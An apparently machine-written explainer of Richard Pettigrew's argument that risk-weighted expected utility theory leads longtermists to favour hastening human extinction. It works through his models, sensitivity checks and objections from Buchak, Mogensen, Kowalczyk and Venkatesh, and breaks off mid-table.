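# Pettigrew's argument that risk-averse longtermists should favour hastening human extinction

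## The longtermist argument and how aversion to risk reverses it

Longtermism is the view that the most urgent priorities are securing a long future for humanity and making that future good. Its defenders usually calculate that the future could hold so many people that a very small improvement in its prospects is worth more, on average, than anything the same money could do for people alive today. In 2022 Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, argued that the calculation instead favours hastening human extinction if we keep the longtermist's probabilities and values and add only an aversion to risk. A risk-averse person gives bad outcomes more weight, and good outcomes less, than their probabilities alone would give them. Pettigrew offers the result as a challenge to longtermism, not as advice.

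"Longtermism" has a weaker and a stronger sense. In 2021, William MacAskill, one of the view's main advocates, settled on defining it as the view that positively influencing the long-term future is "a key moral priority of our time", and he added this definition to his post *'Longtermism'*. Strong longtermism is the view that it is *the* key priority. Pettigrew targets a claim about where the largest share of our resources should go, which is closer to the strong version.

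### Why a small chance of a long future counts for so much

*Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (Pettigrew 2022) begins from a comparison that the philosopher Derek Parfit drew in 1984 between peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit held that the difference between the two wars is far greater than the difference between peace and the lesser war. Pettigrew estimates that the Earth should stay habitable for about another billion years, and that a steady population of ten billion would live 10¹⁹ life-years in that time. A war that kills 99% would eliminate at most about 8,000 billion of those life-years if the population recovers within a thousand years, while a war that kills everyone would eliminate practically all of them, more than a million times as many.

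If extinction destroys that much, even a tiny reduction in its probability is valuable. Suppose one donation buys mosquito nets and has a 90% chance of saving ten small children, each of whom would live another 70 years. That donation is worth 630 life-years on average. Another donation, which lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million billion, is worth about 9,000 life-years on average on Pettigrew's figures.

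Decision theorists call this kind of average expected utility. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets it out, the theory has three parts: a number for how good each outcome is (its utility), a probability for each outcome, and a rule for combining them. The rule is to multiply each utility by its probability and add the products:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

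A rational agent picks the option with the highest total. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill apply this rule to far larger numbers in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the best-known defence of the view. According to Thornley's *Summary* of their paper, they put the expected number of future lives at 10²⁴ or more, so $100 spent on preventing pandemics adds about 200 million lives in expectation. The best near-term charities save about 0.025 lives for the same money.

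Pettigrew's reply went through several versions. A post on a Cardiff University blog, *Choosing a future for humanity* (2021), already included the two imaginary charities of his model and a risk-averse birdwatcher. The full paper followed in January 2022. That August he revised it and retitled it *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022), and the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, published this revision as a working paper. The journal *The Monist* published the final version under the same title (Pettigrew 2024).

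### Four futures and two charities

A donor has three options for a large sum of money. She can keep it, which preserves the status quo. She can give it to the Happy Future Fund, which works to prevent extinction and improve future lives. Or she can give it to the Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a peaceful, painless end to humanity.

Pettigrew evaluates outcomes using total utilitarianism, on which the value of an outcome is the total welfare in it. For simplicity, he counts only human pleasure minus human pain. His unit, the utile, is one human life-year of extraordinary pleasure. The last three columns of the table give the probability of each future under each option, using the figures from August 2022 and from the Monist article.

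| Future | What happens | Utiles | Status quo | Happy Future Fund | Quiet End Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long happy | A billion years with ten billion people at a time, most of them in extraordinary pleasure | 10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁵ | 1.0000101 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.9999899 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Mediocre | A long future of middling lives, or a shorter one of happier lives | 10¹¹ | 0.9899899 | 0.9899999 | 0.9899799 |
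| Extinction | Humanity ends within a century, after middling lives | 10⁴ | 0.01 | 0.00999 | 0.01001 |
| Long miserable | A billion years with ten billion people at a time, most of them in unremitting suffering | −10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | 1.0000101 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.9999899 × 10⁻⁷ |

Pettigrew assumes that the worst pain is as bad as the greatest pleasure is good, so the long miserable future has the same value as the long happy one, but negative. He values the mediocre future the same as ten years in which today's population lives in bliss. Spread over a billion years, that makes a middling life-year worth about a hundred-millionth of an extraordinary one, so this future counts for little beside the two extremes, even though it is almost certain to come about. He makes the long happy future a hundred times as likely as the long miserable one because he grants longtermists their common assumption that the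 great rise in welfare over the past thousand years will continue.

The Happy Future Fund lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 10⁵, and the other charity raises it by the same amount. (Pettigrew writes "one in ten thousand", but this is a slip, since his figures all use 10⁻⁵.) The probabilities of the other three outcomes change in proportion to their original values, so when the Happy Future Fund makes extinction less likely, it also makes the long miserable future more likely.

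Pettigrew gave a more specific reason for this in the January version. Virologists sometimes engineer more dangerous viruses to prepare for them, and an engineered virus may escape or fall into the wrong hands. He thought that research into AI safety and nuclear safety might similarly give bad actors a blueprint. The revised model does not depend on this claim, because it is enough that a charity that keeps humanity going cannot determine how well the future goes.

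Reducing the probability of extinction by 10⁻⁵ raises each of the other probabilities by about a thousandth of one per cent of its value (10⁻⁵ divided by 0.99). In the status quo, the long happy future contributes 10⁻⁵ × 10¹⁹ = 10¹⁴ utiles, so its increase adds about 1,010 million. The long miserable future contributes minus 10¹² utiles, so its increase subtracts about 10 million. The mediocre future adds one million more. In total, the Happy Future Fund gains about a billion utiles over the status quo, and the Quiet End Foundation loses about a billion. If the same money could save a hundred young children for certain, it would add about 7,000 life-years, all of them less pleasant. The Happy Future Fund therefore has by far the highest expected utility of these options.

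### Giving weight to an outcome's rank

Pettigrew challenges the longtermist argument's decision rule and leaves its values and probabilities unchanged. Consequentialism, the view that the best act is the one with the best results, ranks outcomes but doesn't settle how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, so consequentialists also need a decision theory. Most use expected utility theory. Pettigrew thinks they are permitted to use a different theory, and perhaps required to.

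His example in the Monist article is a utilitarian donor called Sheila, who has two options. One will certainly add 49 happy lives to the future. The other has a 50% chance of adding 100 and a 50% chance of adding none. If each life counts as one utile, the gamble has an expected utility of 50, so expected utility theory favours it. Yet it seems perfectly reasonable for Sheila to take the 49. Such caution is usually explained by saying that each further unit of a good matters less than the one before, but that doesn't apply here, since the hundredth life counts for as much as the first. Regret doesn't explain it either. In the 2022 versions, Sheila chose between bird reserves, where she would see 49 new species for certain or gamble on seeing 100, and she might have dreaded the disappointment of seeing none. Pettigrew later replaced the birds with people who will exist only after her death,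 so that she will never learn how the gamble turned out.

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that are harder for expected utility theory to explain than Sheila's case. In the first, most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In the second, most prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. If the utility of nothing is zero, then under expected utility theory the first preference means that 0.10 × u($5m) is greater than 0.11 × u($1m), and the second means that it is smaller. No assignment of utilities can make both true.

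Lara Buchak, a philosopher who set out her alternative in the book *Risk and Rationality* (2013), takes such preferences to be rational and adds a third ingredient to utilities and probabilities. This is the risk function R, which turns a probability into a weight. It runs from R(0) = 0 to R(1) = 1 and rises all the way. Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility (REU), starts from the worst outcome, since the agent is sure to get at least that. It then adds each step up to a better outcome, multiplied by the weight for the probability of getting at least that far. With outcomes in order from worst (u₁) to best (uₙ):

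REU = u₁ + R(P(at least u₂)) × (u₂ − u₁) + … + R(P(at least uₙ)) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

When R(x) = x, this equals ordinary expected utility. When R(x) = x^k with k above 1, the agent is risk-averse, and she discounts a benefit more steeply the less likely it is. A larger k makes her more risk-averse.

Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, works through a choice between a dull, secure job worth 4 and a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of an outcome worth 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, slightly more than the secure job's. When k is 2, the guaranteed 1 counts in full, the 80% chance of at least 3 more has a weight of 0.64, the 30% chance of another 2 has a weight of 0.09, and the 1% chance of a final 1 has a weight of 0.0001. The total is 3.10, which makes the secure job clearly better.

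Sheila's gamble has one step, from no lives to 100, weighted by R(½). She should take the 49 if R(½) is below 0.49, which requires a k of only about 1.03. With k = 1.5, the gamble is worth the same to her as 35.4 lives for certain. The same risk function also fits both of Allais's preferences if the chooser values $5 million between about 1.15 and 1.47 times as much as $1 million.

Some decision theorists handle such cases without a new theory, by keeping expected utility and describing the outcomes more finely, so that winning nothing after turning down a certain million counts as a different and worse outcome than just winning nothing. In *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, first published in 2015, Pettigrew (2020) argued against Buchak that the orthodox theory can be made to accommodate every preference hers can. His argument about extinction takes her side, so a reader who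 prefers his earlier view has a reason not to follow the argument further.

### The reversal

Under REU with k = 1.5, the weight of each of the four futures is R(the probability of doing at least that well) minus R(the probability of doing better). The long happy future is the best of the four, so its weight is (10⁻⁵)^1.5, or about 3.2 × 10⁻⁸. The weight of the long miserable future is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1.5, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. The last two columns of the next table show what a donation to the Happy Future Fund adds or takes away, compared with the status quo.

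| Future | Weight in expected utility | Weight in REU, k = 1.5 | Change in expected utility (utiles) | Change in REU (utiles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long happy | 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ | +1,010 million | +4.8 million |
| Mediocre | 0.990 | 0.985 | +1.0 million | +1.5 million |
| Extinction | 0.010 | 0.015 | −0.1 | −0.15 |
| Long miserable | 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | −10.1 million | −15.2 million |
| Total | | | +1,001 million | −8.9 million |

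Donating to the Happy Future Fund now scores about 9 million risk-weighted utiles lower than doing nothing. Donating to the Quiet End Foundation, which makes the opposite changes to the probabilities, scores about 9 million higher, so the ranking of the three options is reversed.

Almost all of this comes from the reduced weight on the long happy future. The risk function divides that weight by more than 300, while raising the weight of the long miserable future by only half. If a donor discounted the long happy future this much but weighted the long miserable future by its actual probability, the Happy Future Fund would still lose nearly 4 million utiles by her reckoning. The result therefore doesn't require an exaggerated fear of misery, because she gives so little weight to a 1 in 100,000 chance of bliss that a 1 in 10 million chance of its opposite is enough to decide the matter.

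For her, the status quo as a whole is worth about minus 1.1 trillion risk-weighted utiles, far less than the 10,000 for certain extinction within the century. Under the rule, she should choose certain extinction if that option were available.

Pettigrew describes this degree of risk aversion as moderate. In the Monist article he illustrates it with k = 1.6, at which Sheila would rather have 35 lives for certain than a 50% chance of 100, 72 for certain than an 80% chance of 100, and 4 for certain than a 10% chance of 100. Whether this is moderate matters because Sheila's original choice of 49 lives shows only that her k is above 1.03, while the ranking of the charities in this model reverses at a k of about 1.41. Her original choice therefore does not show enough risk aversion to favour hastening extinction. But in the August version, Pettigrew also suggests that most people would think it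 permissible to choose 30 units of some good for certain over a 50% chance of 100, which requires a k above 1.74. Anyone who agrees that this choice is permissible permits more risk aversion than the argument needs.

Pettigrew's revision of August 2022 uses assumptions less favourable to his argument. In his January model, the long happy future was a thousand times as likely as the long miserable one, but the Happy Future Fund added only three units of probability to the happy future for every one it added to the miserable future. On those figures, a k of about 1.04 is enough to put the Quiet End Foundation ahead. In the revised model the ratio is a hundred to one, and the reversal still holds at the levels of risk aversion Pettigrew has in mind.

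Pettigrew also assumes that moral choice follows the same rule as prudent choice and differs only in the utilities. A person keeps her own attitude to risk, but her utilities reflect the goodness of the world rather than her own interests. It follows, he concludes, that a moderately risk-averse person who accepts the longtermist's values and probabilities, and has money to give, should give it to the Quiet End Foundation. He then argues that the same advice applies to people who are not risk-averse at all.

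Pettigrew does not want anyone to act on his argument. He expects some readers to take the result as a refutation of the consequentialism or the theory of value behind the longtermist case, but he writes, "I remain agnostic on the conclusion we should draw." In the Monist article he adds that the conclusion seems wrong to him, though he cannot find the step where the argument fails. He hopes the article will lead readers to think harder about what part attitudes to risk should play in moral decisions, not to redirect their giving or abandon longtermism.

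## What a risk-averse funder should do

Nobody can measure the figures in Pettigrew's model, so a funder who took the argument seriously would first want to know which figures could be badly wrong without changing the ranking of the charities. Pettigrew varied several of them in the August 2022 revision, and the ranking usually stayed the same. He did not separately vary the two that matter most: the probability of the long miserable future and the value of the mediocre one.

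### The condition behind the result

A donation to the Happy Future Fund raises the probability of each of the three futures in which humanity survives by the same small fraction. REU calculates an option's value in steps, starting from the worst outcome, so we can work out how the donation changes each step when R(x) = x^k.

The step from the long miserable future up to extinction is worth 10¹⁹ utiles. The donation makes misery slightly likelier and this step slightly less certain, which costs an amount proportional to 10¹⁹ × P(long miserable). The step from extinction to the mediocre future is worth 10¹¹ utiles and has a weight of about 0.99^k. The last step, to the long happy future, is worth almost 10¹⁹ more and has a weight of P(long happy)^k. The donation makes both of these steps likelier, and each gain is proportional to the step's size times its weight. The constant of proportionality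 is the same throughout, so it cancels. For small shifts, hastening extinction therefore beats preventing it only if:

10¹⁹ × P(long miserable) > 10¹⁹ × P(long happy)^k + 10¹¹ × 0.99^k

On Pettigrew's figures the left side is 10¹². The right side falls below that once k passes about 1.41.

This explains why the ranking held in some of his checks. He first varied the prior probability of extinction, which he had set at 1 in 100. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put it at 1 in 50 when he was writing. He also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's figure of 1 in 6, although that covers every existential catastrophe, including unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia. For any k of at least 1.5, the Quiet End Foundation stayed ahead at every prior probability from 0 to 1. In the condition, the chance of extinction affects only the 0.99 in the last term, and a higher chance makes that term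 smaller. He then let a donation change the probability of extinction by anything from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100, and the ranking held again. For small shifts it had to hold, because the size of the shift cancels out.

Other changes weaken the argument much more. The table shows how risk-averse a donor must be to favour extinction when one figure changes and the others stay the same.

| Change to Pettigrew's figures | Extinction wins if k is above about |
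|---|---|
| None | 1.41 |
| Long happy future worth ten times as much | 1.61 |
| Mediocre future worth ten times as much | 1.75 |
| Mediocre future worth a hundred times as much | 230 |
| Long miserable future has a probability of 1 in 10⁸ | 1.94 |
| Long miserable future has a probability of 1 in 10⁹ | 230 |

A reader asked Pettigrew what would happen if the long miserable future were a thousand to a million times less likely than he assumed. He granted that the result is fairly sensitive to this, but replied that as risk aversion increases, extinction becomes preferable at lower and lower probabilities of misery. On his figures, this holds only down to a probability of about 1 in 10⁸. Greater risk aversion quickly reduces the weight on the long happy future, but barely reduces the weight on the mediocre future, which is almost certain to come about. Below that probability, the mediocre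 future alone outweighs the threat of misery. A donor with a k of 230 would rather add 10 happy lives for certain than take a 99% chance of adding 100, which few people would call reasonable.

Pettigrew's January model gave misery a probability of 1 in 10⁹, and hastening extinction still came out as the better choice. This was possible only because donations in the model did not change the probabilities in proportion to their original values.

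The value of the mediocre future matters for the same reason. Pettigrew sets it at 10¹¹ utiles in the revised model, but in January he had set it at 10¹³, and with that figure in the revised model no ordinary degree of risk aversion favours extinction. Even 10¹³ is not generous, since spread over ten billion people for a billion years it makes a middling life-year worth a millionth of an extraordinary one. A defender of the argument could answer that this category includes many different futures, some with so much misery that they are worth less than nothing. If the mediocre future had no value on balance, the trade-off that Pettigrew described to his reader would hold however small the probability, and a k of 1.8 would be enough at 1 in 10⁹. The argument therefore depends heavily on how good an ordinary human future would be, which Pettigrew assumes.

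Pettigrew later added that his conclusion should also persuade people who can give only a range of probabilities, because every probability in the ranges he tested gives the same ranking. That doesn't help a donor who is unsure how likely the long miserable future is. At k = 1.5, the ranking flips if that probability is below about 1 in 24 million, and it is hard to see what evidence could show whether it is that low.

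### Changing what counts as good

The model counts only human pleasure and pain, but many longtermists think other things matter too. Pettigrew considers several additions to the model and thinks most of them would not change his conclusion.

Counting animals and digital minds adds happiness to the long happy future and suffering to the long miserable one. Pettigrew points out that while human welfare has risen over the past few centuries, the welfare of livestock has plummeted as their numbers have grown, and artificial minds might fare no better. Multiplying every value by the same factor doesn't change how REU ranks the options. If the new minds are artificial ones that would barely exist before an early extinction, only the futures in which humanity survives gain value or disvalue, and the gap between the charities widens. The same is true of larger populations spread beyond Earth. The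 threshold for k doesn't change, because both sides of the condition grow together.

Art, science and philosophy are a more promising addition. If such achievements are good in themselves, they make the long happy future better, while their absence doesn't make the long miserable future worse. Pettigrew accepts that this could make the Happy Future Fund a better choice than hastening extinction. He finds that it does so at k = 1.5 if the long happy future is worth more than about 2.5 times as much as before, and at k = 1.6 if it is worth more than about 8 times as much. (The condition above gives slightly higher thresholds, 2.9 and 9.) This reply depends on donors being only moderately risk-averse, because at k = 2 the factor would have to be about 900.

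Pettigrew rejects the view that the existence of intelligent beings or moral agents is good in itself, however their lives go. He thinks we value humans for their potential to create, to love and to make one another happy, and the people in the long miserable future never fulfil that potential. If human cruelty causes their misery, the outcome may be even worse.

His reply addresses the worst future but not the most likely one, the mediocre future, where people do create and love, and some are happy. If humanity's survival there has a value of its own, a donor who prevents extinction is almost certain to secure that value. At k = 1.5, an extra 600 billion utiles, about a seventeen-millionth of the value of the long happy future, would be enough to put the Happy Future Fund ahead.

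Pettigrew's answer to people who care about satisfying preferences has the same gap. Most of us want humanity to continue, and satisfying that wish might count as a further good. He replies that we want humanity to continue only if its future is good on balance, so the long miserable future would frustrate our wish. He says the same of obligations to past generations, who made sacrifices on the understanding that humanity would go on. Both replies seem right about a billion years of misery. But most people, past and present, would presumably prefer a middling future to none, and that preference counts against the Quiet End Foundation in nearly every case where its work makes a difference.

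### Improving the future instead of ending it

Pettigrew's last check comes closest to what longtermists recommend, since organisations that try to prevent extinction may also spend money on improving the future. He replies that the Quiet End Foundation could do this too, and he lets both charities improve the future equally. Before any change in the chance of extinction, each roughly doubles the probability of the long happy future and divides that of the long miserable future by a number n. At k = 1.5, the Happy Future Fund becomes the better choice almost as soon as n rises above 1. At k = 1.7, the Quiet End Foundation remains the better choice until n is nearly 5, and at k = 2 it is still better when n is 9.

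Pettigrew concludes that the ranking now depends closely on how risk-averse the donor is. But the comparison leaves out an obvious third charity that spends all its money on improving the future and none on preventing or hastening extinction.

Kacper Kowalczyk and Nikhil Venkatesh raise a practical objection in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (2024). They argue that even if avoiding a miserable future matters more than anything else, working directly on what could make the future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism, factory farming, war and poverty, may do more to avoid it than hastening extinction. They add that, whatever one's attitude to risk, a given reduction in the probability of a long miserable future is better if it makes middling and happy futures more likely rather than extinction.

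Their claim follows from the structure of REU. Suppose that two programmes make misery less likely by the same amount, but the first shifts that probability to extinction and the second shifts it to the mediocre future. Both then give the same chance of an outcome at least as good as extinction, but the second gives a higher chance of one at least as good as the mediocre future. Since every risk function gives more weight to a higher probability, REU ranks the second programme higher for both cautious and adventurous donors.

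The Quiet End Foundation is also a very inefficient way to prevent misery. It reduces the probability of every future in which humanity survives by the same fraction, so for each unit of probability it removes from the long miserable future, it removes a hundred from the long happy one and almost ten million from the mediocre one. At k = 1.5, a charity that moved probability from the long miserable future to the mediocre one would do as much good by reducing the probability of misery three-fifths as much.

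This does not prove that direct work is the better use of money, because the comparison assumes cuts of the same size. Someone could reply that extinction removes the threat permanently, while a defeated tyranny may return at any time in the next billion years. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh anticipate this reply and answer that trying to hasten extinction could make a miserable future more likely. Pettigrew stipulates a peaceful, painless end, but they argue that voluntary extinction is unlikely in practice, since most people want children and everyone would have to comply. The remaining methods are violent or destructive, and if they failed to kill everyone, they would leave the survivors in a poorer and more dangerous world.

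Even a slight danger of this kind defeats the argument. In Pettigrew's model at k = 1.5, an attempt at extinction loses its advantage over doing nothing if it raises the probability of the long miserable future by one 17-millionth as much as it raises the probability of extinction. No one could be confident that a real attempt would raise it by less than that.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh claim only that we do not face a choice between extinction sooner and extinction later. They leave open whether sooner would be better if those were our options. A risk-averse donor who accepts their objection has no reason to fund the Quiet End Foundation, but she may still believe that a painless end would be better than carrying on.

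### Risk aversion and the choice of causes

Most work on risk aversion and charity leaves out the option of hastening extinction and asks whether a cautious donor should try to prevent it or help people who are alive now. The answer depends largely on where extinction ranks among the possible outcomes.

Lara Buchak took up this question in a lecture in memory of Derek Parfit (Global Priorities Institute 2019). As Pettigrew summarises her conclusions, we are morally required to spend a fixed sum on averting extinction rather than on the health of people today, but on their health rather than on raising the chance of a wonderful long-term future. Her theory naturally leads to this ranking if extinction is the worst outcome considered, because averting it improves the worst case, which a risk-averse person weights heavily, while a wonderful future improves only the best case. Pettigrew uses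 the same theory but reaches the opposite verdict on extinction because he includes an outcome worse than extinction.

Buchak also distinguishes risk from uncertainty about the probabilities. If a donor can say only that a project's chance of success lies within some range, she can calculate the project's value at the lowest and highest probabilities in that range and take a weighted average. A donor who is averse to uncertainty gives more weight to the lower value. She can be averse to uncertainty but not to risk, or the reverse. Buchak argues in a later article, *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving*, that either attitude can be a good reason to divide one's money among several charities instead of giving it all to the most promising one.

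Laura Duffy put numbers on these attitudes for actual causes in Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, a report from a research organisation that compares ways of doing good. She models three kinds of aversion:

- aversion to the worst states of the world, for which she uses Buchak's REU
- aversion to making no difference, or to doing harm, with one's own money
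- aversion to unknown or very uncertain probabilities

She applies them to malaria nets, road safety laws, campaigns to free hens from cages, two programmes for farmed shrimp, and two projects to reduce existential risk, one fairly safe and the other with a higher expected value but more likely to fail or backfire. Because nobody knows how long the benefits of averting a catastrophe would last, she models each existential-risk project twice, first with benefits lasting 100 to 1,000 years and then with benefits lasting 10,000 to 100,000 years.

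With the longer period, the existential-risk projects are between 5 and about 100 times as cost-effective as the next-best options, both in expected value and under REU. Aversion to the worst outcomes therefore doesn't change the longtermist's ranking. Duffy's eight bad states combine hen suffering, shrimp suffering and the loss of the future in a catastrophe. None of these states includes a long, miserable future, so her REU results don't test Pettigrew's argument.

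Aversion to making no difference leads to a different choice. Suppose a donor can either save 10 people for certain or gamble on saving 1,000. Expected value favours the gamble once its chance of success passes 1%. If she requires at least 3%, Duffy's model suggests that she would not fund any of the existential-risk projects. With a power function like Pettigrew's, that requirement corresponds to a k of only about 1.3, less than his argument needs. But she has no reason to choose the Quiet End Foundation either. Her money would almost certainly change nothing, and if it did change something, it would almost certainly replace a mediocre future with extinction. She would do better to fund the campaigns for hens, which in Duffy's model avert over ten times as much suffering as malaria nets at almost any level of risk aversion. Rethink Priorities now plans to use REU and similar theories alongside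 expected value, partly to find options that look good under all of them.

Some philosophers think a risk-averse funder should end up close to expected utility anyway. H. Orri Stefánsson argues in *Longtermism and Social Risk-Taking* that longtermists should judge a risky policy together with the other risks their society will face, and so accept some policies that would look too risky alone. In Sheila's choice, at k = 1.5, a single 50% chance of adding 100 happy lives is worth about 35 lives to her, less than the 49 she could have for certain. A thousand independent gambles of this kind, taken together, are worth about 49.5 lives each, which is more than 49, because good luck in some offsets bad luck in others. The risks of donations for or against extinction don't offset each other in this way, because humanity's future happens only once and every donation bears on the same outcome.

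Christian Tarsney argues in *Exceeding Expectations* that when we are uncertain enough about how much good and bad the world contains regardless of what we do, the option with the higher expected value is often at least as likely to reach any given level of total value. In those cases, even a risk-averse donor should choose it. The argument works best when this background value is independent of the choice. For a longtermist it mostly isn't, because the greatest uncertainty is about the value of the human future, which the two charities affect. Value elsewhere in the universe might be independent, but our uncertainty about it would have to be very large compared with 10¹⁹ utiles to change what a risk-averse donor should do.

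More recent work has moved towards treating extinction and misery together. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, considers how astronomical suffering, extinction and the loss of future good relate, partly because measures against one risk may increase another. Longtermists' priorities may also be shifting. The forum post *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* reports its author's impression that they now pay much more attention to dangers that would leave humanity alive, such as extreme concentration of power. Pettigrew's own example of what could lead to a long, miserable future is a small oligarchy that enslaves everyone else. A donor who shares his fear of that future could therefore fund work to prevent it without favouring human extinction.

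## Whose attitude to risk should decide for future people

A donor who is not risk-averse can accept the argument so far and still give to the Happy Future Fund. Pettigrew's second conclusion is that she too should give to the Quiet End Foundation. He argues that when a choice affects other people, we should make it using their attitudes to risk, and most people are risk-averse.

### The climbers and the Risk Principle

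Pettigrew first argued for this in January 2022 with a case about eight climbers roped together. Their leader has reached a stretch where a fall would drag the whole group down and injure them badly, and once she starts up it she can hardly turn back. The weather is changing, so she has no time to consult the others. She knows that all eight agree on how likely a fall is, how valuable reaching the summit would be and how bad an injury would be. They differ only in their attitudes to risk. Five would go on and three would turn back, but Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back.

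In the Monist article, Pettigrew replaced the climbing example with one about an indoor event during the COVID-19 pandemic. The organiser can pay for better food or better air filters. She is risk-neutral, and the food has the higher expected utility, but most of her guests are risk-averse enough to prefer the filters. He thinks she should buy the filters. This case supports following other people's attitudes, but only the climbers' case, where the cautious are a minority, supports giving them more weight than their numbers alone would.

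Both cases develop an idea of Lara Buchak's. Under her Risk Principle, we should use a person's own attitude to risk when we choose for him, if we know it. If we don't, we should use the most risk-averse reasonable attitude. (An attitude can be rational, meaning consistent, without being reasonable.) Her reason is that nobody should be able to fault us for taking a risk on his behalf. She thinks we should not take a gamble for an acquaintance if a sizeable minority would refuse it, even if most people would take it, whereas most people liking chocolate ice cream is a reason to buy it for him. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) applies this principle to climate policy, where we choose for people whose attitudes we cannot know.

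The Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, reports Buchak's suggestion that the most cautious reasonable person would care roughly five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half. That makes R(½) equal to 1/6, which corresponds to a k of about 2.6. At that level, a 50% chance of adding 100 happy lives is worth only about as much as adding 17 for certain. Pettigrew's ranking of the charities reverses at a much lower level of caution, so on his figures any donor who followed Buchak's principle would favour extinction.

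Pettigrew considers the principle too strict. It forbids us to take a gamble for an acquaintance if there is a one-in-a-million chance that he would refuse it, yet he could hardly blame us for taking it. Governments may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable citizens think the dangers outweigh the benefits. If a holiday in Budapest is sure to be very good, while one in Bucharest will be either good or wonderful, we may choose Bucharest for a cautious companion, because neither outcome harms him.

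Pettigrew therefore limits the principle to choices that might do harm, and replaces the most cautious reasonable attitude with an average of the attitudes of the people whom the choice affects. As an illustration, he suggests a weighted average of their risk functions:

R(group) = λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂ + … + λₙRₙ

The weights λ add up to 1, and more risk-averse people get larger ones. When we don't know which people will exist, we work out the weighted average for each possible population and then average the results, again giving extra weight to the cautious. Pettigrew cites experiments in which most people are risk-averse and expects this to continue. He therefore considers it plausible, though not proven, that the group's attitude would be cautious enough to favour the Quiet End Foundation, whatever the donor's own attitude.

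### A few risk-neutral people can decide the average

On Pettigrew's own figures, the average he suggests usually favours the Happy Future Fund. A person with a k of 2 gives the long happy future a weight of 1 in 10 billion. A risk-neutral person gives it its full probability of 1 in 100,000, which is 100,000 times as much, so this larger figure largely determines the result when we average their risk functions. If everyone else has a k of 2, the average favours the Happy Future Fund once risk-neutral people have about 1.8% of the total weight in it. If everyone else is at Buchak's limit, risk-neutral people need about 2.3%.

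Giving cautious people extra weight doesn't change this much. If a fifth of the population is risk-neutral, everyone else is at Buchak's limit, and each cautious person counts ten times as much as each risk-neutral one, the Happy Future Fund still wins. Evidence that most people are risk-averse is therefore not enough for the second conclusion, because this method requires almost everyone to be risk-averse.

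The answer depends on how we average. If we average the values of k instead, a population in which 10% are risk-neutral and 90% have a k of 1.5 has an average k of 1.45, just enough to favour extinction. Pettigrew leaves the method open, so the second conclusion still needs a reason to prefer a method that gives the result he needs.

### Going against what everyone prefers

A moral theory that risk-weights total welfare can also violate ex ante Pareto, the principle that we should not choose a gamble if everyone affected prefers the alternative. Pettigrew illustrates this with Ann, who is risk-neutral, and Bob, who has a k of 1.4. We must choose between two plans for them, whose results in utiles depend on a fair coin toss.

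| | Plan 1, heads | Plan 1, tails | Plan 2, heads | Plan 2, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 12 | −8 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | 0 | 0 | 12 | −8 |
| Total | 12 | −8 | 13 | −7 |

Ann prefers Plan 1 because it gives her the gamble, which is worth 2 to her, while Plan 2 gives her only 1. Bob also prefers Plan 1 because it gives him 0, while Plan 2 gives him the gamble, which is worth about −0.42 to him. But Plan 2 produces one more utile in total however the coin lands, so anyone who wants the highest total must choose it, even though Ann and Bob both prefer Plan 1.

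Pettigrew replies that this is no special problem for his view. Any plausible decision theory that values outcomes by their total welfare will recommend Plan 2, including the longtermist's expected utility theory. He attributes the conflict to the difference between Ann's and Bob's attitudes to risk.

Jacob Nebel pointed out that the diagnosis is not quite right, because the conflict can arise even when everyone has the same attitude to risk, as long as it isn't neutral. Pettigrew's later blog post *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) gives an example of this. Asa and Bea can each have 2 utiles for certain, or take a 50–50 gamble in which one of them gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If both have a k of 1.5, the gamble is worth about 1.8 to each, so both prefer the certain 2, even though the gamble guarantees a total of 5 instead of 4.

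Nebel's correction makes the problem more serious for defenders of REU. If Asa and Bea were risk-neutral and agreed on the probabilities, their expected utilities would add up to the expected total, so they could not both prefer the option with the lower expected total. If they are risk-averse, even to the same degree, they could both prefer it. Mogensen notes that expected utility theorists face the same conflict if people disagree about the probabilities.

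### Mogensen's objection

Mogensen argues that we can't justify overriding a unanimous preference by appealing to respect for people's attitudes to risk. He does not claim that overriding one is always wrong, since a utilitarian could deny that. He begins with the Allais choices, presented as a lottery with 100 tickets.

| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1m | $5m | $0 |
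| B | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| C | $0 | $5m | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1m | $1m |

People tend to prefer B to A and C to D. Someone with a k of 2 who values $5 million twice as much as $1 million has both preferences. If $1 million is worth 1 to her, B is worth 1 and A is worth 0.9901, while C is worth 0.02 and D is worth 0.0121.

Mogensen then imagines two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who both have these preferences and get equal welfare from equal sums of money. We must choose one of two gambles for them.

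| Gamble | Person | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | Afryea | $1m | $5m | $0 |
| E | Beom-seok | $0 | $1m | $1m |
| F | Afryea | $1m | $1m | $1m |
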